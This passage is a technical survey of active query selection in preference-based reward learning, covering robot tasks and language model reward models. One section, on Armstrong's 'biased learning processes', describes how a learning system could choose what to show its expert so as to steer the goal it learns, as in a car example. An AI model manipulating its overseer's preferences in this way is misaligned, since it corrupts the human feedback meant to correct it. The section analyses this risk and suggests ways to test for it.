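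The guarantee covers regret but not the number of queries. In the worst case, any method with regret proportional to √T needs a number of queries proportional to T. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues therefore rely on an experiment to show that their method can reduce queries. The task was to balance a pole on a cart in simulation, with a simulated expert and ten runs per method. All versions did about as well as training on the true reward, and the version with experimental design needed far fewer queries. They acknowledge that the method still needs to be tested on harder tasks and with real people.

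D-optimal design also does not use the expert's answers, because the matrix V records how much the compared runs differed, not which one she preferred. Even if her earlier answers show that she strongly dislikes crowding, the system may ask her to compare two runs that differ mainly in crowding, when it could already predict her answer with near certainty.

### Learning only what affects behaviour

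The criteria so far count any reduction in uncertainty about the expert's utility as useful, even if it doesn't change what the robot should do. For example, the incumbent is the best of the three runs under both the third and the fourth hypothesis, so a system choosing among the runs doesn't need to know which of the two hypotheses is true.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer specify what should count as the same. She supplies a function f(w, w′) that is high when two utility functions agree in the respect she cares about. The system then picks the question after which two random draws from the posterior should agree most:

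$$\sum_{q} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\left[P(q \mid w)\,P(q \mid w')\,f(w,w')\right]}{\mathbb{E}_{w}\left[P(q \mid w)\right]}$$

All the averages use the current posterior, so the system can score every candidate question with one set of samples. But it must calculate f for pairs of samples, and the number of pairs grows with the square of the sample size. With a particular choice of f, the formula reduces to mutual information.

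Suppose f is 1 when two hypotheses have the same best run and 0 otherwise. Before any question, two randomly drawn hypotheses have the same best run 37.5% of the time. An error-free answer about X raises this to 75%. Another question might also provide 1 bit of information but separate the first and third hypotheses from the second and fourth. It would raise the figure to only 50%, because part of its information separates the third hypothesis from the fourth, which have the same best run.

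The ranking depends on the choice of f. The version just described ranks X above Y because an answer about Y raises agreement to only 67%, and this version treats a mistake that loses 0.2 points the same as one that loses 4. If f is instead the negative of the utility lost by acting on the wrong hypothesis, Y ranks above X, because the average loss between two draws is 0.05 after an answer about Y and 0.75 after an answer about X.

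*Active Preference Learning Using Maximum Regret* (2020) had used such losses more directly. It looks for two plausible utility functions that would cause the greatest loss if one were mistaken for the other, and shows the expert the best run under each. With the four hypotheses, it compares Y with the incumbent. Ellis and colleagues point out that the method must be able to find the best run for any utility function, which often takes a lot of computation.

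They tested their own approach on problems where the system asks its questions in one setting and uses the learned utility in another. In one, a simulated expert answered questions about how a Sawyer robot arm should feed a patient, and the system then had to judge the movements of a different arm. In another, the system learned about writing quality from comments in an online veterinary forum and then had to judge comments in a philosophy forum. The comments were real, but the researchers drew the weights behind the simulated answers at random.

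They used three versions of f. One checks whether two utility functions predict the same answers, and another checks whether they rank a set of runs similarly. The third, called *EPIC distance*, compares reward functions after removing differences that cannot affect the best policy. Every version they tested did better than mutual information in the new setting, by up to 85%. However, mutual information could not take the new setting into account, whereas f could include examples from it. The results are therefore stronger evidence for giving the system information about where it will use the utility estimate than for an advantage of f when the setting stays the same.

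The experiments also give some reason to doubt the advice to match f to the final measure of success. In the forum problem, the version based on predicted answers did better than the one based on rankings, even when the researchers measured success by rankings. They suggest this may be because the method chooses one question at a time. The method also relies on samples from a posterior, and the researchers leave extending it to deep neural networks to later work.

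### Tolerating false answers

The method of Xie and colleagues keeps a version space even when the utility estimate is a neural network. To keep a single false answer from removing the expert's true utility function, their method, *hypothesis-space batch cutting*, lets each utility function contradict a few answers in every batch. If a batch has N answers and the designer assumes that at most a share γ of them are false, a function w stays in the space if

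$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[w \text{ agrees with answer } j\right] \ge \lfloor (1-\gamma)N \rfloor$$

With batches of ten answers and γ = 0.2, a reward function is kept only if it agrees with at least eight answers in each batch. The true function is always kept if no batch has more than two false answers, and the false answers don't need to be identified.

This tolerance makes each batch less informative. A function that matches each answer only by chance has about a 0.1% probability of passing a batch of ten when γ is 0, 5.5% when γ is 0.2, and 17% when γ is 0.3.

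The system can't list all the networks in the version space, so it works with a sample of 16. It trains them to satisfy a smoothed version of the condition, discards those that still fail, and replaces them with slightly altered copies of the others. It draws queries from pairs of clips with a vote disagreement above 0.75, which requires at least five of the 16 networks to disagree with the rest.

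Xie and colleagues state a bound on the number of queries needed to reduce the share of wrongly predicted preferences to ε, but only for error-free answers. The bound grows roughly with log(1/ε), as in the search for a threshold, and also with the complexity of the class of utility functions, which is very large for neural networks.

In their experiments, a simulated expert ranked runs by a hidden reward, and the researchers reversed a fixed share of its answers in each batch. They compared batch cutting with *PEBBLE*'s method of learning its utility estimate. The table shows the average true reward over five runs.

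| Task | True reward known | *PEBBLE*'s estimate, no false answers | Batch cutting, no false answers | *PEBBLE*'s estimate, 30% false | Batch cutting, 30% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 148.6 | 143.3 | 137.8 | 42.8 | 111.3 |
| Walking on two legs | 472.9 | 444.4 | 459.4 | 277.0 | 417.2 |
| Standing up as a humanoid | 210.1 | 107.0 | 134.7 | 69.3 | 106.5 |

The two methods performed similarly on the first two tasks when all answers were true. When 30% of the answers were false, batch cutting's performance dropped much less than the other method's on those tasks, but both dropped by a similar amount on the humanoid task.

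These tests set γ to the exact share of false answers, which favoured batch cutting. In a separate walking test with 20% false answers, assuming 30% made little difference, but assuming 0% made performance much worse. A designer who doesn't know the error rate should therefore probably guess high.

With real people, the number of false answers would also vary between batches. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being false, a batch of ten has a 32% chance of containing more than two false answers. When γ is 0.2, any such batch would eliminate the true utility function, which has only about a 2% chance of remaining after ten batches. The remaining functions may still produce good behaviour, but the guarantee no longer applies.

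## When active selection gains little or misleads

Actively selecting queries is worthwhile only if the system learns more from them than from the same number of random ones. Researchers test this by replacing the selection criterion with a random draw and keeping everything else the same. In deep reinforcement learning, the results have been mixed from the start.

### Comparisons with random queries

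Christiano and colleagues ran this test in 2017 on their robot tasks and Atari games, with a simulated expert. Their system drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent the expert the 10% on which three networks disagreed most. They report that selection by disagreement made performance worse in some tasks, but they don't name these tasks and show the results only as learning curves. They call their criterion a crude approximation and say that expected value of information would be a better one.

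*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) introduced a benchmark with two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. It compared query-selection criteria on only one of these, making a four-legged robot walk, with ten runs per criterion. Two criteria based on uncertainty did better than random queries. One was ensemble disagreement, and the other picked the pairs for which a single network's prediction was closest to 50:50.

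Choosing queries for variety did no better than random selection and took longer to compute. This criterion treated the states in both clips as one long list of numbers and spread the queries as widely as possible over the candidates. It probably did not help because two clips can differ greatly in joint angles and speeds without differing in anything the expert cares about.

The *B-Pref* results also complicate the advice to ask easy questions. When the simulated expert could call two clips equally good, the uncertainty-based criteria led to more ties than the others but still produced better policies. A recorded tie is informative because it indicates that the two utilities are close.

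Other comparisons also had mixed results. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that selection by disagreement helped in some robot-arm tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. Shin and colleagues found that the gain depended on how many answers the system had before it started choosing queries. With 50 initial answers on recordings of a simulated running robot, the policy scored 41.6 with selection by disagreement and 34.2 with random queries. The gap was smaller with 25 or 100 initial answers. They suggest that 25 answers were too few to make the networks' disagreement meaningful, while 100 were enough to learn a good reward without active selection.

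In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a set of policies for several experts with conflicting aims and estimate each expert's utility separately. They draw their queries at random and report that selecting them by uncertainty brought only a modest gain.

One possible explanation is that neural networks measure their own uncertainty poorly. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, try to improve this by keeping a posterior over the network's weights. With 10,000 weights, the posterior's covariance matrix would have 100 million entries, so they let the weights vary in only a few directions:

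$$\theta = Az + \theta_*$$

Here θ is the full set of weights, θ_* is their value after initial training, and A is a fixed matrix that turns a short list of numbers z into changes to the weights. The system updates its posterior over z after each answer and samples from it to calculate the mutual information of possible queries.

In tests on recorded data, this method learned to predict preferences at least as efficiently as four other methods. The resulting policies were competitive with theirs, a weaker result. Policy performance is also an insensitive test of a utility estimate, as the earlier results with constant rewards showed.

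Active selection can help a lot outside deep reinforcement learning. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) describes a method that helps a person choose a trade-off between several objectives. Replacing its selection criterion with random sampling slowed learning significantly and often made results more variable.

### Questions about behaviour the policy has abandoned

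Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many informative queries are about the wrong behaviour. *PEBBLE* and its successors draw their queries from a *replay buffer*, which stores past experience, so the candidates include runs of policies that the system gave up long ago.

The cleaning robot may have spent its early training spinning in a corner. If the expert has rarely ranked such runs, the networks' predictions may differ widely on whether spinning left is better than spinning right. Her answer would improve the utility estimate overall, but the robot now crosses the room and has to learn how closely it may pass people. Hu and colleagues call this mismatch between the query and the robot's current behavior *query-policy misalignment*.

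In one example, a point has to move from one place in a square to another, with a total of eight queries about five-step segments. When *PEBBLE* chose queries at random or by disagreement, the segments typically came from places the current policy did not visit. Choosing recent segments instead led to much faster learning. In three simulated walking and running tasks, the current policy was also unlikely to take the actions in the segments *PEBBLE* queried. The likelihood rose substantially when the queries came from recent runs.

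Their method, QPA, makes three changes to *PEBBLE*. First, it draws queries at random from the most recent runs, usually the last ten. Second, to learn the value of actions, it takes half of its examples from these recent runs and half from the whole replay buffer. This *hybrid replay* makes the value estimates more accurate where the expert has recently given answers. Third, in a change unrelated to alignment, it cuts 20 shorter pairs out of each pair the expert has compared and gives them all the same label.

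An error bound explains the idea behind the first two changes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim d^\pi}\left|Q_r^\pi(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,a)\right| \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

Q_r^π(s, a) is the true value of taking action a in state s and then following the current policy π, and Q̂ is the system's estimate of it. All averages are over the states and actions that π visits, written d^π. The average error in the estimated reward is ε, and the average error from learning the values is α. With γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 can increase the error in the values by as much as 1. The bound doesn't include reward errors on states and actions that π doesn't visit.

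But the bound covers only what the current policy does. Improving the policy also requires estimating the value of actions it doesn't yet take, and answers about recent runs may provide little information about those.

Hu and colleagues compared QPA with PEBBLE, which chose its queries by disagreement. An error-free simulated expert answered the queries. The table shows results averaged over five runs, as success rates for the three robot-arm tasks and returns for the other tasks.

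| Task | Answers | *PEBBLE* | QPA | True reward known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74% | 80% | 100% |
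| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the higher average in every task and doubled the return in both Walker tasks. In the robot-arm tasks, the differences were small compared with the standard deviation, which was about 40 percentage points in most cases. Using recent queries without the other changes also improved on *PEBBLE* in the three tasks where the researchers tested this. QPA therefore did better with random queries from a suitable pool than *PEBBLE* did with carefully chosen queries from an unsuitable one.

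The advantage was inconsistent in the later experiments of Ni and colleagues. On their six robot-arm tasks, QPA and *PEBBLE* both averaged 53% success after a million steps. QPA did better on three tasks, worse on two, and the same on one. For example, it succeeded 80% of the time at pressing a handle, compared with 42% for *PEBBLE*, but 26% of the time at closing a window, compared with 60%.

Query-policy misalignment also can't explain the mixed results that Christiano and colleagues reported in 2017. Their system drew its clips from the policy's latest runs, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such methods don't have this problem. Selection by disagreement must have hurt performance there for some other reason.

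### Recent runs and a wide range

Querying recent runs limits the range of behaviour the expert sees. If the cleaning robot has never waited to let people pass, the expert can't express how much she values waiting. Hu and colleagues rely on the policy's own exploration to find new behaviour. When they removed the part of the learning algorithm that encourages exploration, performance got worse.

They also tested mixtures in which 20% or 50% of the queries came from the whole replay buffer, and performance declined. But old runs are a poor source of variety, because most of them show worse versions of what the robot does now. A better mixture would add runs that the system produces for variety, for example with one of the methods for generating varied candidates. The experiment doesn't show how such a mixture would perform.

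The pool of recent runs can also be too large or too small. Hu and colleagues tested pools of 5, 10 and 50 runs. With 50, the method lost its advantage in the Quadruped running task, probably because the pool contained too much outdated behaviour. The pool of 5 did not always help either, and they suggest that its segments were too similar for a comparison to be informative.

The coverage theory for linear utilities suggests that including a small share of varied queries slows learning about the current policy only a little. The number of answers needed to learn about a difference is inversely proportional to the share of comparisons that contain it. If nine queries in ten concern the current policy, learning about it takes about 11% more answers than if all of them did. If the tenth query always involves crowding people, learning about crowding takes ten times as many answers as if every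 query did, but without those queries the system could not learn about crowding at all. In practice, the tenth query must cover every other kind of behaviour the expert might care about, so each gets a much smaller share.

A schedule can serve both aims in sequence. *PEBBLE* and QPA start with exploration, so early queries can cover varied behaviour and later ones can follow the policy. Lee and colleagues found that asking more questions early or late in training gave no big gain over an even schedule in most tasks, but they varied the number of queries per session, not the diversity of the queries.

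How broadly the utility estimate must be accurate depends on its use. *LEMUR* has to train many policies with different trade-offs, so it draws all its queries from the initial exploration phase, which gives broad coverage. QPA needs a good estimate only near one policy. The failed relearners in HalfCheetah show the risk of reusing such an estimate. QPA's tests don't rule out this risk because they measured only the policy that trained alongside the estimate.

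### Preferences the utility estimate cannot represent

Uncertainty-based selection assumes that the candidate utility functions include the expert's true one. If they don't, the system can assign high confidence to a false conclusion and stop selecting queries about it.

Suppose the expert wants the cleaning robot to spend half its time along the wall and half in the open. The system assumes that utility is linear in x, the share of time spent along the wall, and starts with two equally likely utility functions, 5x and −5x. Its first query compares x = 0.1 with x = 0.5. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this query provides 0.47 bits of information. The expert picks 0.5 in this comparison and in two similar ones. The system now assigns a probability of 99.8% to more time along the wall being better.

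A comparison of 0.5 with 0.9 would reveal the mistake, because the expert prefers 0.5. But the two remaining possibilities now have such unequal weights that the system calculates an expected information gain of only about 0.005 bits for this query, so it will choose almost any other open question first. Random queries would eventually include this comparison. The linear estimate still couldn't represent her preference, but her unexpected answers would show the designer that something was wrong with it.

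Estimating uncertainty more accurately within the chosen set of functions doesn't solve this problem. For example, Zhou and Biyik's method lets the network's weights vary in only a few directions and assigns no probability to any other network. If none of the networks it allows can represent what the expert wants, its uncertainty estimate cannot reflect that.

A designer can reduce the risk by reserving some queries for random comparisons and checking whether the expert contradicts confident predictions more often than the model's probabilities imply. In this example, the predicted probability that she prefers 0.9 to 0.5 is about 88%. If she chooses 0.5 in all five such comparisons, the designer should suspect that the utility function is wrong, since the probability of that result under the model is about 1 in 40,000.

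### Comparisons that no answer can settle

Selection by disagreement favours unusual clips, because networks tend to make different predictions about behaviour that is rare in their training data. Some of these clips are useful, such as the first to show the robot passing close to a person. Others show a simulator glitch or a robot twitching on its back, and the expert may have no meaningful preference between them.

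When a person cannot compare two clips, the effect of the query depends on how the system records her response. In the work of Christiano and colleagues, people could say they could not compare the clips, and the system then left the pair out of its data. This avoids a false label, but the networks learn nothing from the query. Their predictions may still differ on similar clips, so the criterion can keep selecting them.

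Skipped queries still take time, which a count of answers may not reflect. In a small trial with human preferences, Hu and colleagues let people skip pairs that were hard to judge and did not count the skipped pairs towards the total of 100 answers.

Forcing the expert to choose can mislead the system when she has no preference. For example, a system might start with equal odds on which of two strange movements she prefers. It assumes she picks the one she prefers 88% of the time and repeats the question until it is 99% certain, which happens when one movement is three answers ahead. If she actually answers at random, this takes nine answers on average, and the system ends up confident in a preference she doesn't have.

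Selecting queries by mutual information avoids questions that the system predicts she will answer at random. It doesn't help here, because the system wrongly predicts a reliable answer. A practical remedy is to record ties and skipped queries as data and lower the priority of similar pairs. In *B-Pref*, however, the criteria that led to more ties also produced better policies, which is a reason not to remove every difficult comparison.

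### Validation on selected comparisons

Active selection also affects how a developer should test the utility estimate. When training each network, Christiano and colleagues hold back about 37% of the answers for validation. They adjust the penalty on large weights to keep the validation loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss. This is a reasonable way to detect overfitting, because the training and validation sets come from the same selected queries.

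However, the validation loss does not measure the network's accuracy on ordinary pairs of clips. After the initial queries, the selected pairs are the tenth of the candidates on which the networks disagreed most. If a network judges 60% of these pairs and 98% of the rest correctly, its accuracy is 94.2% over all the candidates but 60% on validation pairs selected this way.

A criterion that favours clearly different clips can also cause the opposite error, because it produces an easy validation set that makes the estimate too optimistic. Testing each network on the queries its own criterion selected is therefore not a fair way to compare two criteria.

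If every pair had a known, nonzero chance of being selected, a developer could correct for the selection by giving more weight to answers about pairs that were unlikely to be chosen. This is impossible when the system always takes the top tenth, because the other pairs are never selected. The simplest solution is to reserve some random queries for validation. If the accuracy is 94.2%, 100 random comparisons estimate it with a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

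Even a random validation set represents only the candidate pool, so it would not have revealed the failures in the robot-arm tasks of Tien and colleagues. A useful validation set also needs runs of the trained policy.

### Influencing the goal that the system learns

A system that chooses what to show the expert may influence which goal it ends up learning. Stuart Armstrong defines when this happens in *Why we want unbiased learning processes*. A *learning process* assigns a probability to each possible reward function after every history of what the system has done and observed. For a reward function R, the expected probability is

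$$\sum_h P(h \mid \pi, \mu)\,\rho(R \mid h)$$

Here h is a history, π is the system's policy, μ is the environment, and ρ(R | h) is the probability that the learning process assigns to R after h. The process is *unbiased* if this sum is the same for every policy, and biased otherwise.

Choosing informative questions doesn't by itself bias the process. If the system's model of the expert is correct, each answer changes the system's beliefs, but the expected change is zero. In the earlier example with two utility functions, an answer was equally likely to move the probability of the first from 50% to 73% or to 27%, so the average stayed at 50%. No choice of question can change that average, because the expert's preference is a fact to be discovered.

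The situation is different if the system's choices help determine the expert's answer. Suppose an expert will want a car to drive fast if it shows her only its flawless drives, and carefully if it shows her typical ones. Finding flawless drives takes time and lowers the car's score by one point under either goal.

| What the car shows | Goal it then learns | Score if the goal is speed | Score if the goal is care |
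|---|---|---|---|
| Only flawless drives | Speed | 5 | 0 |
| Typical drives | Care | 6 | 1 |

Showing typical drives is better by one point under both goals. But a system that maximises its score under whichever goal it will learn compares 5 for flawless drives with 1 for typical drives, so it shows only flawless ones. Armstrong objects to biased learning because it can lead a system to choose an action that is certain to be worse under every goal it might learn. If the probability of learning the speed goal were p regardless of which drives the car showed, flawless drives would be worth 5p and typical drives 5p + 1, so the system would show typical drives.

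This matters in practice only if what the system shows changes the goal it learns. Dandekar and colleagues found that a short video of good or bad driving modestly shifted people's later choices. If the system models the expert poorly, its queries can also change the learned goal even when her preferences stay the same. In the wall example, comparing 0.1 with 0.5 three times led the system to infer that more time along the wall was better. Comparing 0.5 with 0.9 three times would have led it to infer the opposite with equal confidence. The process is biased because the learned goal depends on the choice of queries.

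To steer its goal deliberately, the system would also have to predict this effect and choose actions for the reward it would collect after the change. The selection criteria described so far don't do this. Disagreement and mutual information don't measure the reward a system would earn under its future goal. The expected utility of selection does look ahead, but it assumes that answers reveal a fixed utility, so it assigns no value to changing the expert's mind.

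A reader commenting on Armstrong's essay suggests that the system choose each action using its current estimate of the reward and update the estimate only afterwards. The reader believes that Christiano and colleagues' system already works this way. Armstrong replies that the current estimate depends on the system's earlier actions. The suggestion removes the incentive to steer the estimate, but the system's actions can still influence it by accident.

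Accidental influence is therefore the more immediate concern with the systems described here. It would do lasting harm only if later answers failed to correct the estimate, which is more likely when the system has become certain and stopped making queries. A developer could test for this influence by training several estimates with the same expert but different early queries. If the estimates still differ after many answers, the early queries have influenced the goal.

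## Choosing which answers of a language model to compare

The preference-learning loop applies to language models with a few changes. The prompt replaces the robot's starting state, the language model is the policy, and each answer it samples is a candidate. An annotator acts as the expert and compares two or more answers to the same prompt. Developers usually call the utility estimate a *reward model*.

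Candidates are easier to generate with a language model than in robotics, since sampling sixteen answers to a prompt takes only some computing time. The system can also choose the prompts. But the labels usually come from many people, who may want different answers to the same prompt. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who is struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every sampled answer is secular, the first group can't express its preference by ranking them.

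### Why sampled answers resemble one another

Training on preferences can itself make answers more alike. The usual objective is to maximise the estimated utility U minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model π₀. The best policy under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{U(x,y)/\beta}$$

where x is the prompt and y is the answer. Suppose the starting model gives faith-based and secular answers equally often, and 60% of annotators prefer the secular ones. A Bradley–Terry fit then puts the secular answers ahead by ln 1.5, or about 0.41. With β = 0.1, the trained model gives secular answers with odds of 1.5¹⁰ to 1, or about 58 to 1. A 60% majority among annotators has become 98% of the answers. If the developer samples four answers for the next round of comparisons, there is only a 7% chance that even one of them draws on faith. A larger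 β would preserve more variety, and real training may stop before it reaches this optimum.

Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes less likely words more probable, makes a model's wording more random but doesn't necessarily make the content of its answers more varied. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between temperature and the range of values that models expressed.

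### What people prefer and what models offer

Zhang and colleagues compared the preferences of 15,000 people with the answers of 21 language models. The participants came from nationally representative samples of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel recommendations, and prepared three answers to each: two at opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced. Each participant saw 20 prompts and, for each one, chose among the three prepared answers and an ordinary answer from a Llama model.

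The analysis used two dimensions from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values. People scored 0 for choosing a traditional or survival answer, 0.5 for a balanced answer, and 1 for a secular-rational or self-expression answer. In every country, people's average scores clustered around the balanced position, but many people fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values.

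The models wrote their own answers to the same prompts, and a judge based on GPT-4o classified each one relative to the balanced answer. In English, all 21 models scored almost exclusively on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores were at least as high as the models' lowest scores on both dimensions. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models moved towards traditional and survival values in Hindi.

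The comparison probably exaggerates how much more people vary than models do. People chose among answers that the researchers had deliberately made different, while the models wrote freely. Each person's score is also based on only about seven choices per dimension, so some of the spread is due to chance. Someone who picked at random would score close to balanced on average.

The researchers also sampled four answers to each prompt, the most that annotators usually see at once, and checked which values appeared. Averaged across models, 15% of these sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival answer. An annotator who preferred either kind of answer would therefore usually have been unable to choose one.

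### Generating answers that differ

Developers normally sample each answer independently, so three secular answers in a set don't make a fourth any less likely. In *negatively correlated sampling*, each answer makes similar ones less likely to appear in the set. Zhang and colleagues did this by asking one model to write four answers together, representing diverse values. The instruction didn't name any values, but the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer rose from 30% to 53%.

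They then tested whether more varied candidates help a model learn a preference. They took prompts from PRISM, a preference data set about values and controversial topics, and made three versions of the data set. The first had independently sampled answers from a single Llama model, the second had the original answers from 21 models, and the third had negatively correlated answers from the Llama model. In each version, the GPT-4o judge chose the answer closer to a given value, such as tradition. The researchers trained two sizes of Llama model on these choices with several methods and measured how often the judge preferred each model's answers after training to its answers before training.

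With independently sampled answers, the fine-tuned models won about half the time, as if they had learned nothing. With negatively correlated answers, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. One model that produced deliberately different answers was therefore more useful than 21 models sampled independently. The same judge supplied the labels and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a learner could learn a known preference but did not test whether people would like the trained model. On a hand-labelled sample, the judge was right 86% of the time on the traditional–secular dimension and 78% on the other dimension.

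The researchers used this sampling method to build Community Alignment, a data set of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people from the same five countries. In the first turn of each conversation, annotators saw three answers that a model had written together and one ordinary answer, so they could judge both unusual answers and the model's normal behaviour.

A language model told to vary the values in its answers may still make them alike in length, tone or level of detail. The developer has to anticipate which differences might matter, as she does when choosing what to vary in a robot's behaviour.

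### Measuring similarity within and across models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of similarity across a broader range of prompts. The researchers sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations with chatbots. They converted each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the cosine similarity between embeddings, which is 1 when two point in the same direction. Within a single model, answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, for a social media page about success and wealth.

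These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas would score. Jiang and colleagues give a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers, which usually respond to different prompts, but they note that this only illustrates the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison, between answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of such pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. So two answers that score above 0.8 can still give an annotator a choice between different ideas.

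Some of the effect remains under this stricter comparison. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also checked without embeddings, by having a language model label what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers from 15 recent models and in 90.2% of those from 43 models in the original study. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so these percentages probably overstate the problem for other topics.

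Nobody yet knows whether people's metaphors would be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of them. The human baseline matters less for preference learning than for claims about creativity. If 80.5% of answers mention a river, four answers drawn at random from the pool will all mention one 42% of the time. An annotator who would prefer a different metaphor can't show that by ranking those four, even if most human writers would also have chosen a river.

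Changing the prompt helped somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings, such as asking the model to write as a poet known for startling imagery, and all five increased the variety of the embeddings. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and more answers were impossible to classify. A developer who wants varied candidates should therefore check the ideas in the answers as well as the distances between their embeddings.

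### Selecting prompts and pairs step by step

Given a pool of prompts and answers, the system must select which comparisons to send to annotators. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) describes BAL-PM, a method that selects a batch in six steps.

1. A language model with fixed weights computes an embedding of each prompt, and of each prompt together with each of its two answers. The system needs to do this only once.
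2. Several small networks, called *adapters*, learn from the labels collected so far to predict which answer people prefer.
3. The system calculates the mutual information of each unlabelled pair from the adapters' predictions.
4. It adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already selected.
5. It selects the pair with the highest total, reduces the bonus for similar prompts, and repeats this until the batch is full.
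6. People label the whole batch, and the system retrains the adapters from scratch.

If Û is the mutual information and c is the weight of the bonus, the total for a pair of answers y₁ and y₂ to prompt x is

$$\hat{U}(x, y_1, y_2) + c\left[\log D(x) - \frac{1}{d}\,\psi\big(n(x)+1\big)\right]$$

D(x) is twice the distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour among all prompts, so prompts in sparse regions get a larger bonus. The count n(x) is the number of already selected prompts closer to x than its k-th nearest neighbour, and d is the number of dimensions of the embedding. The digamma function ψ grows roughly like a logarithm, so the first prompt counted in n(x) lowers the bracket by 1/d, the second by 1/(2d), and the third by 1/(3d).

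The bonus keeps near-copies of the most uncertain pair from filling the batch. When Melo and colleagues selected pairs by mutual information alone, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct. With the bonus, almost every batch contained only distinct prompts until the pool began to run out.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, estimate what a comparison would reveal without training several networks. They look only at the reward model's final layer, which computes a weighted sum of features, so the theory for linear utilities applies to it. They use *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely an answer would determine the weights. If v is the difference between the features of the two answers and p is the predicted probability that people prefer the first, the Fisher information under the Bradley–Terry model is

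$$p(1-p)\,v v^\top$$

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the predicted preference is 50:50 but 0.02 when it is 98:2. Unlike D-optimal design, the criterion therefore gives little weight to comparisons whose outcomes the system can already predict. The best pairs have very different features but only moderately different estimated rewards. Shen and colleagues also report that comparing answers to different prompts makes better use of labels.

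### How many labels selection saves

Some methods train the language model without a separate reward model. The most common is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which treats

$$\hat{r}(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

as the utility of an answer. An answer scores highly if training has made it more likely than it was under the starting model. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, choose the pairs with the largest gap in this implied utility. These are the pairs on which the model is most confident, so the criterion runs counter to the usual advice to ask about uncertain cases.

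DPO gives the most weight to comparisons where the model is confidently wrong. With a gap of 4, a comparison gets a training weight of 0.98 if the label contradicts the model and 0.02 if it agrees. With no gap, the weight is 0.5 either way. If the model's confidence were accurate, it would be wrong on less than 2% of pairs with a gap of 4, so their average weight would be about 0.04 and selecting them would be wasteful. Selecting pairs with large gaps can work only because the model is often wrong when it is confident, and Muldrew and colleagues found many such mistakes among the selected pairs.

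They tested it on two models with about 800 million parameters each. One completed film reviews in a positive tone, and the other summarised Reddit posts. GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. The win rates below are against the starting model for the reviews and against human-written summaries for the posts, averaged over nine runs.

| Task | Labels | Random pairs | Most confident pairs |
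|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256 | 76% | 82% |
| Film reviews | 512 | 84% | 87% |
| Film reviews | 768 | 88% | 90% |
| Reddit summaries | 256 | 55% | 56% |
| Reddit summaries | 384 | 55% | 58% |
| Reddit summaries | 512 | 56% | 60% |

For the reviews, 512 selected labels worked almost as well as 768 random ones. For the summaries, 384 selected labels did slightly better than 512 random ones.

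Melo and colleagues tested BAL-PM on existing human labels. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts. When they tested the same predictor on summaries of news articles, the reduction was 68%. Selecting by mutual information alone was no better than random selection on the Reddit posts. With base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, the reduction on these posts was still between 31% and 33%. However, they measured only how well the system predicted preferences and did not train a language model on the result.

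*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reports that *double Thompson sampling* needed far fewer queries than passive selection to reach high performance. The method is posterior sampling with answers in place of policies. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it naturally favours comparisons between better answers.

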